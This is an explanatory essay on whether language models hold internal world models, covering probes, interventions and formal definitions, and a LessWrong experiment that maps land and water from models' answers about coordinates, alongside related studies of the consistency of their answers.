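# Language models' internal models of the world, and how to study them apart from their accuracy

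## What it means for a language model to contain a model of the world

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In research on such networks, a *world model* is an internal state that has a simple, checkable relation to some part of the world. For example, it could be a pattern of numbers from which a researcher could read where a city lies or which squares of a game board hold a piece. Researchers have looked for world models in networks trained on ordinary prose, records of games, taxi routes and the paths of planets. They have found a good deal but disagree about how to interpret it. Some take the findings as evidence that the networks recover facts about the world behind the text. Others see summaries of how people use words, or loose collections of shortcuts that happen to give the right answer.

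A language model can contain a world model that is distorted or false, and it can also give correct answers without containing one. Its *accuracy*, or how closely its answers match the facts, is therefore distinct from what it represents, although arguments about language models often treat the two as the same.

World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) traces the phrase "world model" to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. The phrase is also used now for systems that output part of an environment, such as video generators. Such a system may or may not contain a world model in the sense above.

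### How researchers look inside a network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model is trained to predict the next token. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including "mat" and "banana". During training, a program runs the model on existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable, whether or not the text is true.

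A language model computes its prediction through many layers of arithmetic. It first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that depends only on that token. Each layer then mixes in numbers from earlier tokens, so the list for "sat" comes to depend on "cat" as well. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*, and most claims about world models are about them. Activations differ from input to input, while the parameters stay fixed after training.

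People can't read a property such as latitude directly from several thousand activations, so researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a network that translates English into French. To find out whether its first layer carries information about the language of the input, a researcher runs many sentences through the network, records the activations at that layer, and trains the probe to predict "English" or "French" from those activations alone. If the probe also predicts well on sentences outside its training set, the layer carries that information.

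Most researchers prefer a *linear probe*, which can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. The restriction matters because the probe is also trained. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, imagines a network trained on game moves that stores only a compressed copy of those moves. A powerful enough probe could decompress the moves and compute the board position from them, so its accuracy wouldn't show that the network itself represented the board. A weighted sum is too simple to do that computation.

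Even a linear probe can mislead, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, warns that it is not obvious what follows from a good score. A good score may be not much better than a simple baseline. Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, described probes on networks given instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. The probes recovered the exact state of about 75% of the beakers, but assuming that no beaker ever changes gives 63%. A probe may also pick up a property that is only correlated with the one of interest. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, report on probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones. These scored above 80% on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the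 capital of France", so the probes had probably not learned to detect truth. A failed probe is even less conclusive, since the network may hold the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information. To test that, researchers need an *intervention*, in which they change some activations, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes as expected. Goldstein and Levinstein give the toy example of the prompt "I ate these", after which "apples" should be more probable than "apple". If changing the activations for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" the more probable word, the network was using the information that was edited. Interventions can also be ambiguous, as Yetman explains. A network may hold the same information in several places, so damaging one copy changes nothing. One set of activations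 may also carry several properties, so editing one property disturbs another.

Kenneth Li's essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023), illustrates the two methods with a story. A crow outside a window hears two people call out their moves in a board game and starts calling legal moves of its own. One day, one player finds birdseed on the windowsill laid out like the current position, which corresponds to a successful probe. The other player then rearranges the seeds, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which corresponds to a successful intervention.

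### The dispute

The best-known wording of the sceptical view comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who in 2021 called a language model "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". They reason that because the training text consists of forms, a learner can extract from it only how forms combine. Bender and Alexander Koller had argued the year before that a language model would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to keep answering coherently in unfamiliar situations. Yetman, who quotes both papers, points out that the 2021 sentence has two readings. It may describe the task, which makes it trivially true, because every language model outputs tokens according to how tokens go together. It may instead describe the method as a random draw from an enormous stored table, a claim that experiments can provide evidence against.

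Marcus (2025), in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, argues from behaviour. By a world model he means a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities, and he complains that one cannot point to the place in a language model that holds everything about a given person, as one could in a database. In his most telling example, he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight in chess, and it said no and explained the rule correctly. Yet in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT had a queen do exactly that. Arguments from error rates age quickly as models improve, but this one depends on the stated rule and the move not having come from one underlying picture of the game.

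The opposing view is that a model may need to represent the world to predict text well. Someone who tells a story or writes instructions has a state of affairs in mind, and the text describes how it changes. Andreas argues that inferring that state and working out how it will change is a good way to predict the next sentence, and perhaps the only really reliable one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) decoded the board of the game Othello from a network that had learned only from lists of moves. Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, calls this a compelling demonstration in his letter *Does AI Understand the World?* He adds that a language model tuned to follow instructions in English will also follow them in other languages, which he finds hard to reconcile with mere parroting. Ng says he has little doubt that what holds for Othello also holds for human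 text, but this is a long extrapolation because Othello has only 64 squares and a handful of rules.

Melanie Mitchell requires more of a world model than Ng does. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), she describes the world models behind human understanding as compressed, causal and open to simulation, meaning that they leave out most detail, represent what causes what, and can be run to make predictions. She contrasts them with a bag of heuristics, a large set of narrow rules. She gives the example of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and learned to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy, because malignant lesions in the training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. A system with enough such rules could seem to have a world model until it met a case they did not fit. In early 2025 Mitchell judged that strong evidence for abstract world models in language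 models was still missing.

Some of this disagreement is about the definition of a world model. Marcus requires an explicit store that can be updated, which is more than any probe could establish. Mitchell requires a model that captures causes and allows simulation. Ng accepts a board position that a probe can decode. The same network could meet Ng's definition and fail the other two.

### Maps, orreries and simulators

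Andreas suggests treating "model" as a matter of degree and asking which questions a given model lets its user answer. His example is the solar system. With a printed map of the planets, a reader can answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance, such as how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury. Such a map may still get other things wrong, and one of his maps shows the planets' relative sizes but ignores their positions. However, a reader can't use any map of this sort to predict where the planets will be in three weeks.

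An orrery is a clockwork model of the solar system with a crank that moves the planets along their orbits, so a user can find the next eclipse. But the gears fix the orbits, so to learn what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, someone would have to compute the new orbits and rebuild the machine. A simulator that calculates the motion of the bodies from the laws of physics can also be used to answer that question, but it needs far more computation and takes more work to set up. In her summary of the scheme, Mitchell adds a lookup table at the bottom, which holds only the answers to a fixed list of questions.

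Andreas places language models somewhere between maps and orreries. He cites experiments in which researchers edited a network's activations so that it represented Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple. The edit did not update the network's information about Google. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere, which leaves the rest of the map unchanged. People also disagree about whether a map counts as a model at all, since one can extract rough maps from simple counts of which words occur together.

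### A definition that experiments can test

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer a definition that covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions. They illustrate it with an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner and with a real network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's group noticed that a single neuron in this network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and did so as well as the best purpose-built systems of the time.

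| Part of the definition | Robot vacuum | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| World, $W$ | A living room | Reviewers and their feelings |
| Observation, $\alpha$ | A camera | Writing and collecting reviews |
| Input, $X$ | Camera images | Review text |
| Internal state, $Z$ | Activations at some layer | Activations of the neurons |
| Read-out, $g$ | A simple function of the activations | The value of one neuron |
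| World model, $M$ | The robot's place on a floor plan | The writer's sentiment |
| Output, $Y$ | Signals to the motors | The next character |

The network turns input into output. Cutting it at some layer gives two stretches, $f_1$ from the input to the internal state and $f_2$ from there to the output. The last ingredient is a modelling function $\varphi_1$, which leads from the world directly to the simplified description $M$. The internal state contains a world model if

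$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

Suppose a person looks at the living room and marks the robot's position on a floor plan. Separately, the camera takes a picture, the network's first layers process it, and the read-out turns the activations into a position. If the two positions agree, the network contains a model of where the robot is.

Without further limits the definition would be empty, because anyone could choose an arbitrary read-out and call its output $M$. Li and colleagues therefore require both the read-out and the modelling function to belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes beforehand. For the read-out, the class might be weighted sums or the values of single neurons. "Simple" is harder to define for the modelling function, because nobody has a formula for a living room or a reviewer's mood. In such cases Li and colleagues accept functions that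 a person can understand, which in practice are often labels that people supply. They concede that this criterion is vague.

A less obvious trivial result is finding in the network what was already in the data. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly off the input. If a sensor delivered the robot's coordinates to the network, we would learn nothing about the network by finding them again three layers later. The sentiment neuron seems to pass this test. Its counterpart in the input is a single character, and no single character is enough to determine a review's sentiment.

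This condition excludes more than one might expect. Weighted sums of the entries in a table of how often words occur near one another already give rough information about gender, geography, and which capital belongs to which country. A network that took such tables as its input would not have learned that information itself. Li and colleagues say more work is needed before the places and dates that other researchers have decoded from language models can be called learned. A similar problem follows from a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If $n$ numbers describe a system and only one number is recorded from it at each moment, then under mild conditions $2n+1$ successive readings together form a smoothly deformed copy of the full state. A network that predicts the next reading might therefore appear to have reconstructed a hidden system when the copy was already in the data. One safeguard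 is to check whether the read-out works equally well when a random function replaces the trained layers.

A world model counts as *emergent* if one cannot simply read it off the output either. For example, a representation of sentiment would be unsurprising in a network trained to report the sentiment of a text.

Both conditions could hold for information that the later layers ignore, so Li and colleagues add a causal test. Radford's group had already run one. They held the sentiment neuron at zero while the network wrote, and human judges found the resulting text negative; held at one, it gave positive text. In symbols, let $h$ pick out some aspect of the output, here its tone. The world model is *causal* if some function $\varphi_2$ predicts that aspect from the model alone:

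$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g.$$

The neuron accounts for the tone but not the particular next character, so this internal model is causal but incomplete. A later paper raised questions about the neuron's role in prediction, and Li and colleagues consider its results unclear.

Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately. Li and colleagues accept this, and so they also accept that a network may rely on a world model for part of its work and on brittle heuristics for the rest. Mitchell's two alternatives can then both be true of the same network.

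### Right answers without a model, and a model without right answers

Some researchers infer a world model from performance, but Li and colleagues do not, even when performance is perfect. They note that it would be easy to write a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe without error by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. Calling that table a model of the game would explain nothing. The distinction matters in practice because people who argue about world models usually want to know what a system will do outside the test, where two systems with the same score can behave very differently.

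*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) formally defines learning a world model as recovering the hidden variables that generated the data, up to some simple transformation. Two networks that solve a task perfectly get the same score, even if only one of them recovers the hidden variables, so the score cannot be used to distinguish them. Which solution a network learns can depend on its *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when the examples fit many rules. The paper assumes that networks favour simple functions and that variables take only two values. It proves that, for a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than one that uses the hidden variables. With many tasks, recovering the hidden variables first can be simpler overall, because each task may become simpler once they are available. This happens when the reductions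 in complexity add up to more than $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of hidden variables. Predicting all kinds of text arguably amounts to many tasks at once. If so, there is some reason to expect world models in language models, though the theorem does not show that any particular model has one.

Success or failure at a task is not enough to show whether a language model contains a model of the world. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who must fetch her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street, or turned right at every corner out of habit and reached the school by luck because of the town's layout. She could also have an excellent map and fail to arrive because a road was closed.

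The map may be inaccurate. A subway map straightens the tracks and spaces the stations evenly, so distances measured on it would be badly wrong. It is still a map of the subway, because it shows the order of the stations and the connections between lines correctly, and passengers use it to plan their journeys. Yetman's own example is a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map.

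Philosophers differ on what role error should play in the definition. Jacqueline Harding, whose account Yetman discusses, has three criteria for activations to represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they can misrepresent it. Yetman drops the third, though both accounts allow a representation to be false. He argues that success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether it is correct, since the same accurate map leads one driver to her destination and reliably leads another astray if he holds it the wrong way round.

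### Five questions to keep apart

A probe tests whether a property can be decoded from the model's internal states. For the result to be useful, the probe should work on new examples and do better than the same kind of probe applied to the raw input or to an untrained network.

Only an intervention can show whether the network uses a representation, and the result has to be specific. If a researcher edits the representation thought to encode a city's latitude so as to move the city north, the network's answers about the city's climate and neighbours should change to fit a more northerly location. An edit that merely garbles the text doesn't show what the representation encoded.

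*Is it coherent?* A model's outputs are coherent if they could all describe the same state of affairs, whether or not that state of affairs is real. Coherence can't be judged from a single answer. Herrmann and Levinstein give the pair "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", which a model should judge either both true or both false. Distances offer a stricter check. If a model puts two towns 100 kilometres apart and a third town within 50 kilometres of one of them, the third cannot be 400 kilometres from the other. Marcus's jumping queen is also a failure of coherence. Coherent answers can still be false. Someone who believed that Sydney was where Perth is would give consistent distances from it, but nearly all of them would be wrong.

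Most benchmarks report only accuracy, which is hard to separate from decodability because researchers usually train probes on the true values. If a network held a map of the world at twice its proper width, a linear probe would correct the width, and the score would not show the distortion. If the network firmly placed a few cities in the wrong location, the score would drop, just as it would if the network represented locations only vaguely. Herrmann and Levinstein still recommend starting with cases where the network very probably has the facts right, much as an interpreter of an unknown language begins by assuming that speakers are mostly right about everyday things such as the weather. Once a method works on those cases, researchers can use it to look for systematic falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy, coherence and use as matters of degree.

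A *systematic error*, one that recurs in a pattern, may reveal where a representation came from, while random errors reveal little. Many European charts of the seventeenth century show California as an island. They are still charts of California, and the mistake is informative because mapmakers copied it from one another, so historians can trace it from chart to chart. A language model's errors have more possible causes. The fault may lie in the training text, the inductive bias, the probe, or the *elicitation*, which is how someone put the question. Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing one and checking whether the error changes too. They can rephrase the question, fit a different probe, or train a second network on altered text.

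## A map of land and water drawn from a model's answers

A language model trained only on text has never seen a map, although much of that text is about where things are. In August 2025, henry, a writer on the forum LessWrong, published *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, an experiment that maps the globe from a model's answers about single points. The method uses only outputs, so henry could apply it to commercial models whose activations outsiders can't examine. For the same reason, the maps alone can't show that a network contains a world model. They show how a model's answers about thousands of places fit together, and readers have argued about why they do.

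### One question for every point

For most models, henry sampled a point every two degrees of latitude and longitude, which makes 180 columns and 90 rows, or 16,200 points. The prompt gave a point's coordinates and told the model to say "Land" if the location was over land, "Water" if it was over water, and nothing else. Each point was a separate question, so the model could not use its earlier answers.

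The program did more than record which word came back. It compared the log probabilities of the two words, that is, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each as the next token. Suppose that at some point "Land" has a log probability of −0.4 and "Water" has −1.2. Raising $e$ to these powers gives probabilities of 0.670 and 0.301. The missing 0.029 belongs to all the other tokens the model might have produced, and henry's calculation leaves them out:

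$$p_{\text{land}} = \frac{e^{-0.4}}{e^{-0.4}+e^{-1.2}} = \frac{0.670}{0.670+0.301} \approx 0.69.$$

The pixel therefore shows a 69% chance of land. That figure depends only on the gap between the two log probabilities, which is 0.8 here. Values of −5.4 and −6.2 would give the same pixel, even though the two words would then have a combined probability below 1%. A pixel shows the relative probability of the two words, but not how likely the model was to produce either of them.

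Some companies don't disclose log probabilities, so henry usually asked their models the same question four times at temperature 1 (Willison, 2025). At that temperature the program picks each token at random with the probability the model assigns to it, so the share of "Land" answers estimates the probability of "Land". But four answers allow only five possible shades: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%.

The estimate is also noisy. A point whose true value is 69% will come out at 75% about 41 times in 100, at 50% 27 times, at 100% 23 times, and below 50% the remaining 9 times. Neighbouring points with the same true value can therefore look different, and some of the speckle on the maps of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models probably comes from sampling. Some may have another cause, since henry asked one Gemini model eight times per point and saw no smoother picture. But doubling the samples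 only reduces the typical error at a point with a true value of 69% from 23 to 16 percentage points.

### From a blank sheet to continents

henry began with Qwen 2.5, a series of models of different sizes from the Chinese company Alibaba. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, gave land everywhere. The next, three times as large, tended to place land in the north-east quarter of the map and water in the south-west, which is a fair first approximation to a planet with most of Eurasia in one quarter and much of the South Pacific in the other. At 7 billion parameters there were three separate masses, which henry called Proto-America, Proto-Oceania and Proto-Eurasia. Rough versions of Africa and South America appeared in the next model, and the step after that mostly tidied the edges. Some errors lasted longer. One reader noticed that Australia was still far too big at 72 billion parameters.

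The smallest model's map may be all land because the model has no information about where land is, or because it favours the word "Land" so strongly that the map hides weak differences between places. Plotting each point's preference for "Land" relative to the average over all points would distinguish these cases by making any such differences visible.

The quality of the map depended on more than the model's size. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave a much better map than the company's later Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so well that henry suspected the company had trained it on synthetic geographical data. The map from GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in that family, was far less coherent.

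Further training had unexpected effects on the maps, which varied from model to model. A Qwen 2.5 model trained for programming gave a much worse map than the general-purpose version, and henry concluded that the extra training had been destructive. But DeepSeek-V3, another large Chinese model, gave almost the same map after further training to write mathematical proofs. Hermes, a retrained version of the largest Llama 3.1, gave a map with similar outlines but more extreme probabilities. henry was most surprised by one of OpenAI's models, whose chat version gave a very different map.

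A reader compared this change to turning up the contrast in an image editor and then moving the brightness slider. Suppose that chat training replaces $d$, the log probability of "Land" minus that of "Water", with $3d + 1$. The point from the example above, with $d = 0.8$, goes from 69% to 97% land. A point with $d = -0.2$ goes from 45% to 60% and changes from water to land, although the model has learned nothing new about it. If this is all that happened, every point keeps its rank, and anyone could recover the old map by undoing the two adjustments. The same may or may not be true of the programming model. Its map could look ruined even if its knowledge is intact, so henry's inference that training destroyed something first needs a check of whether undoing such adjustments recovers the map.

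henry considered ranking the models by the mean squared error of their maps against a true map, but decided that a ranking would lose too much of what the pictures show. Arithmetic supports the decision. Land covers about 29% of the Earth, so if pixels are weighted by area, a map with water everywhere has an error of 0.29 and a uniform grey map at 50% has 0.25, though neither contains any geography. A map with recognisable continents, all shifted by ten degrees, might score little better than the grey map. Without a measure, however, the comparisons depend on henry's visual judgement, and nobody can tell which differences between two maps exceed the noise.

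### What the smooth shapes suggest

The smaller models' inaccurate maps show large, smooth, roughly elliptical blobs of land. In the comments, henry argued that a model that had simply memorised places would produce spikes of land around populated places and uncertainty between them, because cities occur in text far more often than empty steppe. henry took the blobs as evidence that the models had compressed what they read, that they had some internal notion of geographical distance, and that continents were natural units for them.

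The case for compression is fairly strong. The training text can hardly contain an answer for each of 16,200 evenly spaced points, many of them in open ocean, so a model that gives sensible answers there must be generalising. Distance is harder to establish, because the questions consist of numbers. A reader pointed out that anyone who knows that 15° N, 12° E and 15° N, 14° E are both land can be fairly sure that 15° N, 13° E is too. A network that gives similar answers to similar numbers would produce smooth blobs even if it didn't represent the numbers as positions on a globe.

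Another reader tried what3words, a service that names every small square on Earth with three unrelated words. Even with web search, GPT-5 concluded that a square in Westminster, in central London, was probably sea. This is weak evidence about GPT-5's knowledge of London, because neighbouring squares have unrelated names and a model can know them only by memorising the service's table. But it confirms that henry's method relies on addresses that let a model interpolate between nearby places.

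Some features of the maps clearly come from the numbers in the coordinates. One of the Qwen maps shows a cross along the points where latitude and longitude have the same value, such as 30° N, 30° E and 30° N, 30° W. Nothing on the Earth's surface follows those lines. *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions* (Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar diagonal in GPT-4o's answers about which points lie in the Sahara. It also reports stray cells around 0° N, 0° E, a spot in the Atlantic where geographical databases have many erroneous records. The paper suggests that the diagonal could be independent of the task, and henry's cross gives that some support because it came from a different task.

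However, a language model has to learn the number line before it can interpolate between coordinates, because it receives each coordinate as a string of tokens. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* that nearby coordinates may differ in several tokens while distant ones share many. For example, 100 shares two digits with 180 but none with 99.

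Chu and colleagues also tested how far models generalize beyond the nearest training examples. They trained three open-weight models on place descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, each paired with its location, then asked the models to describe places in parts of the cities left out of the training data. As a baseline, they reused the descriptions of the four nearest training locations. The scores below measure similarity in meaning to the real description, with 1 as a perfect match.

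| How the model received the location | Los Angeles | London |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: four nearest listings | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Label of a grid cell | 0.49 | 0.51–0.52 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.53–0.54 | 0.55–0.56 |
| List of 144 numbers that vary continuously with position | 0.54–0.55 | 0.56 |

The models given coordinates as text slightly outperformed the baseline, so they did more than copy from neighbouring locations. Those given grid labels, which don't indicate which cells are adjacent, did worse than the baseline. Chu and colleagues then grouped the activations for each location and plotted the groups on a map of Los Angeles. With continuous input, the groups formed compact districts. With text coordinates, the map had abrupt breaks and many isolated patches, and in models without the extra training the groups were scattered almost at random.

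These results give henry's argument mixed support. Smoothness depends partly on how the location is presented to the network, which favours the rival explanation. But text coordinates did not automatically produce smooth regions, so what the models learned is still needed to explain the smooth continents in henry's maps. Describing a few streets also takes much finer detail than outlining Africa, so a model could have a serviceable map of the world without having any map of Los Angeles.

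The two explanations make different predictions near the poles and at the edges of the map. A degree of longitude spans about 111 kilometres at the equator but only 19 at 80° N. If a model's answers vary with distance on the globe, its blobs should stretch sideways towards the top of a rectangular map. If they vary with the numbers, the blobs should keep their proportions. Answers at 179° E and 179° W should also be similar if distance on the globe matters, because these longitudes are close together there, though they lie at opposite edges of the map. henry reported no measurements of either effect. *There is a globe in your LLM*, by jacob_drori, describes more direct evidence from inside one network, where linear probes recovered the coordinates of landmarks from their names.

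### Stored knowledge and the way of asking

Several readers doubted that the maps show the models' geographic knowledge. One thought that "blind" overstated the result, because the training text surely included public tables of coordinates such as GeoNames, a database of place names, and OpenStreetMap. The maps might then show only which patterns had survived from those tables. By one estimate, 18.7% of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used for training, contains addresses, coordinates or similar information. henry replied that the exact question was very unlikely to be in the text, and that similar experiments on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, had also produced maps of country borders and of biomes such as forest and desert.

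The objection is probably right about where the information came from, but the source doesn't settle what the models built from it. A cartographer also works from tables of positions. Evidence that the network retrieves entries one by one would count against a world model, but a list of named places has few entries for open ocean. To answer "Water" there, a network must treat the absence of places as informative or use other knowledge about seas and coasts.

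Another reader thought that the method underestimates the models. A person may know geography in detail, and even be able to draw the world from memory, without being able to say what lies at 15° N, 13° E. Others replied that a person could draw the map, lay a grid over it and look up the point. But the model in henry's experiment has to answer with the next token, without writing anything down first. It must have learned the shape of the land and the meaning of the coordinates, and it must combine them in a single pass through its layers, so a failure in any of these gives a bad pixel.

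Experiments outside henry's post lend some support to this objection. GeoLLM, a 2023 project by Manvi and colleagues, found that language models hold enough geographical information to predict population density, wealth and income. According to *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), that knowledge is nearly inaccessible if the prompt contains only latitude and longitude. Models can be very precise when asked for the coordinates of a named place. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's answers for one landmark had a typical error of 268 metres. In another set of answers, the average position was 316 metres too far north, but repeated answers scattered by less than 20 metres in either direction. At two degrees per pixel, henry's maps are roughly a thousand times coarser than the 268-metre error. However, a model may have memorised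 a landmark's coordinates, and a good answer for a famous place doesn't show whether the model knows anything about the land around it.

A different task might reveal knowledge that questions about coordinates miss. In March 2023, one reader had asked GPT-4 to draw countries, including New Zealand and the United Kingdom, with p5.js, a library for drawing shapes in a web browser. The reader thought some of the results were better than henry's map of the same model. An early drawing of Australia was little more than a blob, but a second prompt produced a boxy version with more of the relative positions right. The reader concluded that GPT-4 had far more geographical knowledge than henry's questions had revealed.

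henry had deliberately avoided drawings, on the grounds that a requested picture would be a caricature with little connection to the model's actual knowledge. This is too quick, since a caricature must also come from something the model has stored. But the comparison isn't clean. A model writing code can see the points it has already placed and fit the next one to them, and it may have learned an outline of New Zealand from other people's code without knowing where New Zealand is. henry also tried having models fill in the whole grid in one conversation, which would give them the same view of their earlier answers, and got messy results. A different reader proposed a more useful test, which is to check whether the errors in a model's drawings match the errors in its coordinate map. If Australia were too large in both, the two would probably have a common source.

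Another reader tried the method on the Mandelbrot set, an intricate shape. It consists of the numbers $c$ for which the rule "square the last result and add $c$", starting from 0, never grows without limit. For $c = -1$ the results alternate between −1 and 0, so −1 belongs to the set, but for $c = 1$ they go 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 does not. The set also includes complex numbers, whose two parts give each one a position on a plane. When GPT-4o was asked about one point at a time, its answers formed mostly vertical bars, which lined up with the larger parts of the shape but missed even its basic structure.

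This result is a useful control for the interpolation hypothesis. If any pair of numbers were enough for a smooth and roughly correct picture, the main body of the Mandelbrot set should have appeared, so the maps of the Earth must depend partly on what the models had read about the Earth. The result also shows how much a model's answers can differ from what it knows. GPT-4o can presumably state the rule, but working out whether a point belongs to the set takes many steps, and the prompt allowed only one token. The reader also mentioned that an earlier, longer prompt had given a better picture, although it should have made no difference.

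### Whether one map lies behind different questions

A model that used a single map would make the same mistakes however someone asked. Correct answers can't test this, because any two correct answers agree whatever produced them. Suppose two ways of asking each give wrong answers at 20% of points. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong at about 4% of points, while a shared map would push the overlap towards 20%. A large overlap wouldn't prove that the map is shared, because some points, such as those near a coast, are harder than others, and a choice between "Land" and "Water" has only one wrong answer. Numerical answers are more informative, because two errors can match in size and direction.

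Wolfram and Schein used this reasoning to study GPT-4o in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper. The model's mistakes stayed the same when they changed the phrasing or language of the prompt, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same underlying information often got inconsistent answers. They concluded that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect a single universal world model. The finding about language also gives some reason to doubt, at least for GPT-4o, a reader's suggestion to henry that Asia might look better if someone asked in Japanese.

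In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) measure how stable a model's answers are under rephrasing by splitting the variation in those answers into three shares that add up to 1. The first comes from changes in what the user wants to know, the second from changes in wording that keep the meaning fixed, and the third from variation among answers to the identical prompt. For example, suppose we count "Land" as 1 and "Water" as 0, and two phrasings get "Land" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7 at one point, and 0.3 and 0.1 at another.

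- The averages for the two points are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from the overall mean of 0.5, so the difference in place contributes a variance of 0.3² = 0.09.
- Each phrasing lies 0.1 away from the average for its point, so wording contributes 0.01.
- Random draws contribute the average of $p(1-p)$ over the four cases, which is 0.15.

The total is 0.25, of which place accounts for 36%, wording for 4% and chance for 60%. Using log probabilities removes the need to draw samples, so the share due to chance disappears and place accounts for 90% of the remainder.

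Kunievsky and Evans applied the method to questions that call for a numerical estimate, in areas such as travel, health and personal finance. They changed the quantities in each question to change its meaning, and produced paraphrases by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. Five models gave about 1.77 million answers. In the two smallest, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, meaning accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers and chance for most of the rest. In the three larger models, with 12 to 70 billion parameters, meaning accounted for about half. Wording also had more influence on the larger models, because the smaller models' answers were mostly noise, which left little variation for wording to explain.

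Consistent answers can still be wrong, as Kunievsky and Evans point out. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) reserves "hallucination" for answers that change under rephrasing and treats stable wrong answers as ordinary errors. Consistency may even go with more errors. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce material, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether it met the original request. In a medical test, the more self-consistent models were also more prone to mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across only ten models, but it is enough to rule out using self-consistency as a proxy for accuracy.

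Kunievsky and Evans's method doesn't detect the inconsistency that Wolfram and Schein found, though. "Is this point on land?" and "Which country is this point in?" have different meanings, so a variance split would count the difference between their answers as legitimate. Detecting the inconsistency requires comparing the maps that the two questions produce.

Karimi and colleagues came close to this in 2026, and their study is also the closest to a repeat of henry's experiment. They divided four regions without agreed boundaries into cells 20 kilometres across and asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the centre of each cell. In one prompt they asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the point lay in the region, or for California, whether it was north or south. In the other they asked for a grade between 0 and 1. Because nobody can say exactly where the Alps end, the study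 mostly tests coherence and agreement instead of accuracy. In the table, overlap is the number of cells that both models included, divided by the number that at least one included.

| Region | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3: overlap | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3: correlation of grades | GPT-4o and Gemini: overlap | GPT-4o and Gemini: correlation of grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
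| California | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Kashmir | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Sahara | 0.23 | 0.60 | not tested | not tested |

For the Sahara, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 included mostly different cells but graded them in a fairly similar way. Two models with similar gradients and different cut-offs would produce this pattern, with the cut-off acting much like the brightness slider in the chat model's map. DeepSeek-V3's grades were smooth in all four regions. They scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on Moran's I, a statistic that is near 1 when neighbouring cells have similar values and near 0 when values are scattered at random. Its yes-or-no maps were blocky and fragmented, and on their own would have wrongly suggested that the model had hardly any map.

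A cut-off can't easily explain the results for Kashmir. GPT-4o and Gemini both included 64% of the cells that at least one of them included, yet their grades had a correlation of only 0.25, and Gemini's grades were so patchy that their Moran's I fell to 0.33. Gemini's yes-or-no answers and its grades look as if they came from different sources, or as if producing a number introduced errors that answering yes or no did not.

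All three models were old by the time the study appeared, and newer ones are harder to test this way. A reader of henry's post who tried to use GPT-5 for the Mandelbrot set found that its interface had no setting to turn off the reasoning it does before answering. That reasoning made thousands of questions expensive. It also changes the experiment, because a model that can write out intermediate steps might sketch a coastline and check the point against it.

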